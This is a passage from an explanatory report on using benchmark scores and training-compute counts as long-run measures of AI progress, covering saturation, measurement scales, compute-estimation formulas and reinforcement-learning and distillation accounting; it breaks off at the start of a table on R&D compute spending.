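# Physical-input series and benchmark series as long-run references for AI progress

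## What a long-run reference for AI progress has to do

Researchers, companies and governments track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with two main kinds of number. The first measures what goes into building an AI model, the program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. These inputs are the arithmetic computers perform to build the model, the chips they use, and the money spent on those chips. The second is the model's score on a test. Either kind works for comparing two models released in the same month, but comparisons across a decade are harder.

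Someone who wants to know in 2030 how far AI has advanced since 2020 needs a quantity that was measured the same way throughout, and tests rarely stay useful that long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, which would hide the gap between them. A count of arithmetic operations has no such ceiling, and an operation in 2030 is the same as one in 2020. But it measures the effort put into AI, and people who ask about progress usually want to know about results or danger.

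### Operations, training and tests

The basic unit of AI computing is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of the A100, an AI chip from Nvidia. Its top speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so in a week at that speed it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks such figures, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single A100 running at top speed would need about 50,000 years to perform that many operations.

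Training gives a model its abilities. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, which a computer changes repeatedly during training so that the model does better on a mass of examples. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and uses rewards. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to good answers or completed tasks.

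A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage a model gets right. Leading models eventually score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them, which is called saturation. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, this usually takes one to three years.

### From inputs to harm

Money buys chips, which run for weeks to perform the operations that train a model. Bengio and colleagues say that frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) also depends on data and on algorithms, the methods that turn computation and data into a working model. Better algorithms let a model reach the same performance with less computation, so the level of ability that a given number of operations produces keeps changing. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range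 of benchmarks.

Additional training operations first lower the pretraining loss, the average error a model makes in predicting text it has not seen. Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk through three correlations. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. All three correlations are weak. Performance on some tasks has fallen as models grew. Some abilities have appeared in jumps while the loss fell gradually, or have seemed to, since a test that accepts only exact answers hides partial progress. Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that training compute is only a very crude proxy for risk.

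Computation also matters after training. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps tend to give better answers. A finished model's capability therefore depends partly on how much computation its user is willing to pay for, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

The harm a model causes depends on more than its capability, meaning what it can do. It also depends on how the model is deployed, often inside a larger system with safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and notes that a model which helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. Whether it does depends on how many people want to misuse it, how able they are, whether they can get access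 to it, and how well prepared society is. Heim and Koessler add the balance between offense and defense. If defenders gain as much from a new model as attackers do, the extra capability may add little danger. But greater capability also raises the stakes when a model fails, because people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily.

The eight measures that the following sections take up sit at different points along this chain.

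| Measure | Unit | Place on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark score | Percentage of tasks right | Capability |
| Training compute | FLOP | Inputs |
| Fixed compute threshold in law | A set number of FLOP | Inputs, though lawmakers use it to pick out models that might do harm |
| Hardware price-performance | Computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar | Inputs, at the step from money to operations |
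| Price of reaching a fixed benchmark score | Dollars | Both ends of the step from inputs to capability: the score stays fixed and the cost moves |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Points on a scale fitted to many benchmarks | Capability |
| Time horizon | Hours of skilled human work | Capability, in a physical unit |
| Pretraining loss | Average error in predicting text | Between operations and capability |

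Nothing in the table measures harm itself, which is at the far end of the chain. Estimates of risk exist, but Koessler and colleagues consider them still highly unreliable. Measurement gets harder along the chain. An engineer can measure a chip's energy use directly, but not a model's capability. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) compares capability to the traits that psychologists study, which researchers have to infer from indirect signs such as success on tasks. These signs can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often overstate how useful a model is in practice because real work is messier than test questions. The questions may also have appeared in some models' training data.

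### What "twice as much" can mean

The eight measures also differ in the arithmetic they allow. The standard account, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), distinguishes several kinds of measurement by how much the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the runner in second place beat the runner in third, but not by how much. Any renumbering that keeps the order keeps all the information.

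An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and both are steps of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit these temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio is no longer two because the conversion adds 32 as well as multiplying by 1.8.

A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so changing the unit multiplies every value by the same number and keeps their ratios the same. A four-meter plank is still twice as long as a two-meter plank when both are measured in feet. FLOP are a count, and counts are also on a ratio scale. Zero FLOP means no computation took place. Twice as many FLOP means the same chips working at the same rate for twice as long, or twice as many chips for the same time.

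Twice the benchmark score does not mean twice the capability. Suppose model A answers 20 out of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 40, twice as many. If we add 100 easy questions that both models get right, A has 120 out of 200 and B has 140. B's score is now only a sixth higher than A's, although neither model has changed. The ratio changed because the easy questions shifted the scale's zero point, as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also points out that a small step in a benchmark score can be a giant leap in capability, or the opposite. As a measure of capability, a raw score can therefore be safely used only to rank models.

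Fitting one scale to many tests, as Epoch AI does for its ECI, may do somewhat better. Perrier classes a fitted capability score as an interval scale, a leaderboard position as ordinal, and training time or energy as ratio scales. Epoch AI's reporting matches this. As of November 2026, its *Trends in AI* gives the growth in training compute for frontier language models as a ratio, fivefold a year since 2020, and the rise in the top ECI score as a difference, 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, an ECI value has meaning only in comparison with other models' values.

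Even those differences are disputed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports the objection that one can stretch or squeeze any fitted scale without changing the order and get an equally valid model, which would leave only a ranking. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) looks for something stronger, a ratio scale, in a new AI test that sets the difficulty of its questions with the help of a reference model. If the scale has a true zero, changing the reference model should only multiply every ability score by a constant, like converting between kelvin and rankine, two temperature scales that both start at absolute zero. So far this is an exploratory check and not one of the paper's research questions.

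Some statisticians criticize Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to its revival as a guide for statistical software, which in their view ignores decades of work on data analysis. But their objection does not justify claims such as "twice the score" when the ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

### Stability, interpretability and relevance to risk

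A ratio scale is an advantage in a long-run reference, but it is not enough on its own. The following sections apply three tests to each measure.

A series is stable if its values refer to the same quantity over the years, for example in 2020 and in 2030. It can lose stability when it reaches a ceiling or when its tasks or counting rules change. Fixed reference points help, as freezing and boiling water do for thermometers. AI tests often use human performance as the reference point, but *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that a human baseline is not much use once a harder test replaces the one it belonged to. Heim and Koessler call training compute "durable" and contrast it with capability benchmarks, which may soon be out of date.

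Interpretability here means whether a reader can tell what a change in the series means, not the study of a model's inner workings. Knowing that a new model used ten times the FLOP gives a reader only a vague idea of what it can do, even though the increase in computation is exact. Fitted scores are even harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, put GPT-5 at about 2.6 on their scale and concede that a reader can learn little from the number alone.

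A series is relevant to risk if it moves with the danger AI poses. Koessler and colleagues hold that capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk and that training compute is a more distant one. But Heim and Koessler observe that there is often a trade-off between how easily something can be measured and how closely it tracks risk. The literature on safety tests raises similar demands. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) asks, among other things, whether differences in score are comparable across models and over time, and how the tasks relate to the real-world harms they stand for.

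A series can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a laboratory might train a new model every two years and record both the electricity used in training, in gigawatt-hours (GWh), and the number of hacking exercises the model completed.

| Year | Electricity for training | Hacking exercises completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 GWh | 15 of 100 |
| 2028 | 40 GWh | 95 of 100 |
| 2030 | 20 GWh | 30 of 100 (new, harder set) |

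Suppose that each model is a better hacker than the one before. The electricity record is stable, since a gigawatt-hour in 2030 is what it was in 2026, and it is easy to interpret, since it shows that the 2030 model took half as much electricity as its predecessor. But electricity use fell because training methods improved, while the danger grew, so the record fails on relevance to risk. The exercises are relevant to a real kind of harm, but they fail on stability, because models had solved nearly all of the first set by 2028 and the laboratory had to write a harder one. Anyone who compares scores across the two sets directly will conclude that the 2030 model is a worse hacker than the 2028 model. Scores are hard to interpret even within the first set, since nobody can tell from a rise of 80 exercises whether the 2028 model could break into a bank. And if the laboratory then keeps the 2030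 model away from outside users, the risk that criminals will misuse it drops, but the figures in both columns stay the same.

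## Single benchmark scores and their ceiling

A benchmark separates models well only while they get some of its questions right and others wrong. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. GSM8K had little room left to show further progress by then, and the mock AIME became useful only once models improved. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 6% on the mock AIME, and o1 scored 73% a month later. By August 2025 GPT-5 was at 91%, which left little room for progress on that test too.

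### Why the middle of the range tells the most

Epoch AI uses an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to describe how a model's score depends on its ability:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If the questions are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one can answer most of them, and the curve is steep. A test that mixes easy and hard questions has a flatter curve, so it stays useful over a wider range of ability but separates similar models less sharply.

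Take a test with 198 questions and a steepness of 1.

| C − D | Expected score | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 99.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 144.8 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 194.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 196.7 |

Raising ability from 0 to 1 adds 46 correct answers, while the same gain from 4 to 5 adds two.

Any score also depends partly on luck, because a different 198 questions of the same kind would suit some models better and others worse. The standard error measures this luck and, for a score s on n questions, is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, which gives 3.6 percentage points at 50% and 3.2 at 73%. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 4.7 points. The 23-point gain from 50% to 73% is therefore about five standard errors, far too large to be luck. The gain from 98.2% to 99.3% is 1.1 points, or about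 one standard error, and two equally able models would differ by at least one standard error about a third of the time.

A longer test would help, but it would have to be much longer. The information each question gives about ability is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 in the middle of the curve and about 0.018 at a score of 98.2%. Matching the middle's precision at that score would take 14 times as many questions, or about 2,800. Comparing two models question by question also removes some of the luck, since both face the same questions, but near the ceiling they differ on only a handful of them.

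The bottom of the curve is just as flat, and multiple-choice tests flatten it further. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average. If the curve starts from that floor, a model that moves from five units below the test's difficulty to four units below gains less than one point, about a fifth of a standard error. Some models score below the floor. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, because it often got no credit for answers that weren't in the required format.

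### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. If the best scores cluster at a lower level, it calls the benchmark stagnated, and a new kind of model may make the benchmark useful again. The definition of saturation does not use human performance, because models can still differ from one another after they have all passed the human level.

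Akhtar and colleagues drew their benchmarks mainly from 61 reports by AI developers and from highly cited papers. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties. The analysis uses 14 of these properties, including age, number of questions, answer format and whether the questions are public. The team measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index equals 1 when the top five models have the same score and falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points, and the index was 0.22.

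Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks are saturated, because 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high. This result depends heavily on how they calculate noise. In the standard error, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. This makes the noise look much larger. With all 500 questions in the formula, the index for MATH-500 would be about 0.14, which counts as low. When they tested the same change on all their benchmarks, the ranking by saturation changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five.

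The index also leaves out half of the definition, because the formula doesn't measure how close scores are to a ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly, has an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%. For GPQA Diamond, the study lists top-five scores between 82.9% and 87.7%, which give an index of about 0.88. The best score has since risen by more than eight points. So the top five models were hard to tell apart on the 29 benchmarks, but some of those benchmarks still left room for higher scores.

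The study also asked which properties protect a benchmark.

| Property | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five years old | The trend with age alone is not statistically significant, though age is one of the two most consistent predictors in a joint analysis |
| Many questions | Less saturation; the other consistent predictor | Partly built in, since more questions shrink the noise term in the index |
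| Expert authors | Less saturation than other benchmarks of similar age | The groups differ in age, which is hard to separate out fully |
| Secret questions | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private |
| Free-form answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference | |
| Varied wording instead of templates | No significant difference | Only 14 benchmarks used templates |
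| Several languages | Less saturation at first sight | These benchmarks were on average 16 months younger |

Popularity also made no difference after the researchers controlled for age. The result on secret questions is the weakest in the table because comparing 4 benchmarks with 56 could reveal only a very large effect.

### MMLU and GPQA Diamond

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in September 2020, has four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-3, then the best-known large language model, scored 43.9%. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra that December. In a little over three years, models had covered most of the range between guessing, which scores about 25%, and a perfect score. Other researchers then made a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with ten options per question, which lowers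 the expected score from guessing to 10%. The list of evaluations on *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes MMLU-Pro and a multilingual version of MMLU but not the original.

GPQA appeared in November 2023, when MMLU was close to its ceiling. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions that people could not answer by web search alone. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

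GPT-4 scored 38.8% in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The later scores below come from *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a record kept by Vals AI, a company that tests models.

| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% |

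Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) described GPQA as "clearly saturated" after remarkable staying power. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, on September 4, 2026, but still publishes results. The highest score it lists is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

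In Vals AI's final GPQA Diamond ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads and Claude Fable 5 is tenth. They are 2.3 points apart, or four and a half questions, which is about one standard error, so the order of the top ten means very little. Google has the top score, but Artificial Analysis placed it seventh among AI companies on the Intelligence Index in the same month. Part of that contrast comes from the index's other tests, which include long office projects. However, GPQA Diamond could no longer have shown a difference in scientific reasoning even if there was one.

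Test settings can change a score by more than a year of progress does. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page listed GPT-5.1 at 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 3.4 points, while Vals AI lists 86.6% for a model of the same name. Anthropic announced 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and suspects that different settings explain the gap. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA Diamond scores agree closely with its results. Still, anyone who builds a long series from several testers' figures may mistake a change of settings for progress.

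### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

The ceiling of a test is often below 100%. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 94% therefore has only one point left to gain, not the six its score suggests. A model that scores above 95% has matched some of the errors, perhaps by luck, because it makes the same mistakes as the question writers, or because its training data included the answer key.

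*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found several kinds of error in MMLU. For some questions, the source gives B as the answer, but MMLU lists C. Other questions lack the context needed to answer them. Because checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) presents a method that picks out suspicious ones for experts to review. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it picked had problems.

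Another sign of a wrong key is that the strongest models agree on a different answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks questions by a measure that picks up this pattern and flags 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analyzed. If all six keys were wrong, a perfect model would score about 96.4%, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's current score. But the study treats the keys as correct, because people outside these fields can't judge them reliably. It suggests that models that know a little may instead be falling for GPQA's wrong options, which are written to look plausible to non-experts, while weaker models guess at random. Until specialists recheck these questions, nobody can tell whether the best models can still gain a few points on GPQA Diamond.

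Coding benchmarks have worse problems, because they usually run a model's program against a set of tests that can themselves be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. The ceiling is not necessarily 70%, because broken tests can raise scores by accepting faulty programs as well as lower the ceiling by rejecting correct ones.

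Leaked questions raise benchmark scores. Many benchmarks are public, and developers train models on large parts of the web, so the training data may include the questions and answers. Suppose a model would get 60% on new questions but has memorized a fifth of the test. It gets all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, for a total of 68%. A better model that would get 80% on new questions scores 84% with the same leak, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 20 points to 16.

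Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples, and a study in which models filled in missing parts of real test questions with suspicious accuracy. They also report OpenAI's conclusion that scores on SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, increasingly reflect whether a model was trained on the relevant code. None of this shows how many points leaks added to a particular model's score. Estimating that requires comparing the model's results on the original questions with its results on new questions of the same difficulty, which few benchmarks have.

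When Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, it also doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40%, to make it harder for companies to game the results. Keeping questions secret makes a high score more believable, but models that really improve will still reach the top of the test. This is consistent with the finding that private benchmarks saturate about as much as public ones.

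### What a passed test leaves open

The great advantage of benchmarks over any count of inputs is that they record what a model does. Suppose a company trains two models with the same number of operations but removes everything about viruses from one model's training data. A test of practical virology could reveal a difference that training compute doesn't show, and that difference is what matters to someone worried about biological weapons.

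Tests of dangerous capabilities therefore measure risk more directly than counts of computing operations or dollars spent. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and warns that flawed tests can mislead those decisions. A dangerous-capability test is most useful while models still fail it, because a model's failure at a harmful task is evidence of safety if testers have tried hard to get its best performance.

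A test provides much less information once models pass it. On the 198-question test above, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence that C − D is more than about 4.2, but it would set no upper limit. A model just above 4.2 and one far above it could both answer every question correctly.

Harder tests can make progress measurable again for a while. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one feature of the classic format, in which tasks are text-only, quick for a person to do, easy to grade and within the reach of human experts. Its examples include unsolved mathematics problems and tasks such as making a program run faster, where a model can keep improving after it passes the human baseline. These tests take more time and money to make. They also start a new series, which only a common scale such as the ECI could join to the old one.

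A single benchmark score is therefore stable only for the few years when the best models score in the middle of its range, and only if testers keep the same settings. It is easy to interpret as the share of tasks completed, but not as an amount of ability, especially near the ceiling. Its relevance to risk depends on the tasks. A well-made test of a dangerous skill can be highly relevant, but it stops tracking growth in that skill once models pass it.

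## Training compute: how the operations are counted and what goes unreported

Training compute has no maximum, so it cannot saturate as MMLU and GPQA Diamond did. But nobody can find the figure by examining a finished model. If the developer does not publish it, researchers have to estimate it from the model's size and training data, or from the chips used to train it.

### Two ways to estimate it

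One method counts the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The adjustable numbers inside the model are its parameters. During training, the computer first runs each token through the model to get a prediction. In this forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. A backward pass then works out how to change every parameter so that the prediction improves. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four FLOP. The total is six FLOP per parameter per token:

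training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and adds that this was almost 50 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 2 model.

Text used twice in training counts twice toward the number of operations. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters used for that token count. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token needs a twentieth of the operations it would need if it used them all.

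The formula is approximate. It leaves out part of the arithmetic for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, because that part grows with the length of the text and not with the number of parameters. This may be why the formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 9.5 × 10²³.

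The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. They lose the rest mostly by waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how its staff fill in their database of AI models, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30% to 50%. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and 90 days are about 7.78 million seconds. A company that trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization therefore performs

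100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about eight times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations at 30% utilization and 3.8 × 10²⁶ at 50%. Because outsiders usually have to guess the utilization, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows the model's size and the amount of training data.

For some models, Epoch AI knows neither the size nor the hardware, and it may then estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. Part of the input series therefore depends on the tests it is supposed to be independent of. If a company reached a high score through better methods, the estimate will overstate the compute it used. Epoch AI warns users to exclude these estimates from any study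 of how compute and benchmarks are related.

Each record in the database has a confidence label that gives a 90% range. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which charts the same data, describes the evidence behind each label. The last column of the table below converts the possible error into months of growth at a fivefold annual rate, Epoch AI's current estimate of the trend.

| Label | Possible error, up or down | Example of the evidence | Months of growth |
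|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | A paper that gives the number of chips and the days of training | 8 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | A detailed leak | 17 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | The compute of other models with similar abilities | 26 |

If a speculative estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of training. A growth rate fitted to many models is more reliable than any single estimate, since errors in different directions partly cancel. An error that changes every estimate by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, but an omission that becomes proportionally larger over the years distorts it.

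### Fivefold growth a year

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, which is the fivefold annual growth reported in its *Trends in AI*. Among the top five models, the total increase is about 10,000-fold. The 90% interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold. Over six years, fourfold growth would multiply compute by about 4,100 and sixfold growth by about 47,000, so even this fairly narrow interval leaves the total uncertain by a factor of about eleven. In 2024, Epoch AI's estimate was four to five times a year.

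In its work on language models, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. The series therefore tracks the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

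Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into its sources. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three rates multiply to 3.6, a little less than the 4.2 Epoch AI measured directly for that period, because the records for different models lack different details. Utilization may have improved by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable figures. Including the top 5, 10 or 15 models made no significant difference to the growth rate.

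The length of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, a pace that cannot continue. A company that trains a model for a year is stuck with the methods it chose at the start, and a competitor that begins later with better chips and algorithms can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that the largest runs will reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

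When Epoch AI fitted its 2024 trend, it left out the Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Most of their training compute went into simulated games, which supplied the data they learned from. Including them would have made growth look faster before their release and slower after it. Using training compute this way was unusual at the time, but language models now go through a similar process in reinforcement learning, so the decision to leave out such systems has become more important.

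### Reinforcement learning in the count

In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts at a task, which takes a forward pass, or two FLOP per parameter, for each token. Training on those attempts takes another six, so *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts eight FLOP per parameter for each token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts ten because it adds a forward pass through a reference model, which is used for comparison during training. The formula for Llama 3.1 405B used only pretraining tokens, so it would omit any compute used for reinforcement learning.

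For a long time, leaving out the compute used after pretraining, in the stages called post-training, hardly mattered. According to Epoch AI, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The omission began to matter more around September 2024, when new reasoning techniques made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

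Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning, then keeps pretraining the same for its next model but raises reinforcement learning to 10. A count of pretraining alone stays at 100, and a complete count rises only from 101 to 110. But if Epoch AI is right about the value of post-training, the new model could improve as much as if pretraining had risen to 1,000. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new post-training techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance, but the estimate comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

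A complete count of training compute would soon show growth in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the company in the example would reach 100 units after eight months, as much as it uses for pretraining, and any further increase would clearly raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that such rapid growth could continue for little more than a year. A count that covers only pretraining would have been nearly complete in 2023 but might miss half the computation used to train a model today, and an omission that grows in this way distorts the trend.

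It isn't entirely clear whether the main database's training-compute figures include fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model. Our World in Data describes its figure as pretraining plus fine-tuning, but Epoch AI, which supplies the data, says it records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

The hardware method includes reinforcement learning whenever the reported chip time does, but it tends to overestimate the operations performed, because chips run less efficiently while a model generates text, as it does during reinforcement learning. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. If the 100,000 H100s above spent half of their 90 days on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and ran at 40% for the rest, they would perform about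 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider who assumed 40% throughout would estimate 3.1 × 10²⁶.

### Help from larger models

Developers can also improve a model with computation they spent on a different one. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives a formula for the cost:

C = 6N<sub>s</sub>D + 2N<sub>t</sub>D + 2N<sub>s</sub>D<sub>gen</sub>

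N<sub>s</sub> and N<sub>t</sub> are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, D is the number of training tokens, and D<sub>gen</sub> is the number of tokens the student generates. The middle term counts the operations the teacher needs to process and score all the training text. The formula excludes the operations used to train the teacher.

These choices make a large difference for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. *Scaling with Collapse* lists three totals for it.

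| What the total includes | Training compute |
|---|---|
| The model's own training | 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, with extra forward passes | 2.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, with the teacher as well | 5.80 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last step adds 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the paper's figure for training the larger Gemma 3 27B. All three rows describe the same model, so they have the same benchmark scores, but the highest total is more than four times the lowest.

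A teacher model can also write training text, known as synthetic data. A developer might train two models with 12 billion parameters each on 12 trillion tokens each, one on ordinary web pages and the other on clear explanations written by a much larger model. The formula of six FLOP per parameter per token gives the same training compute for both, even if the second model turns out far better.

Adding the teacher's training to the student's total would reveal the difference, but Epoch AI treats whether to do so as an open question. If a company made five students from one teacher, their combined totals would count the teacher's training five times. The teacher may also belong to someone else. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude to train on them. A complete record of the work done on MiniMax's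 chips would include none of the operations that trained Claude.

### Experiments and answers

A final training run comes after many trial runs, most of which don't result in a product. Denain and Wu compared spending on the final runs of released models with total spending on compute for research and development (R&D) at three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

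| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
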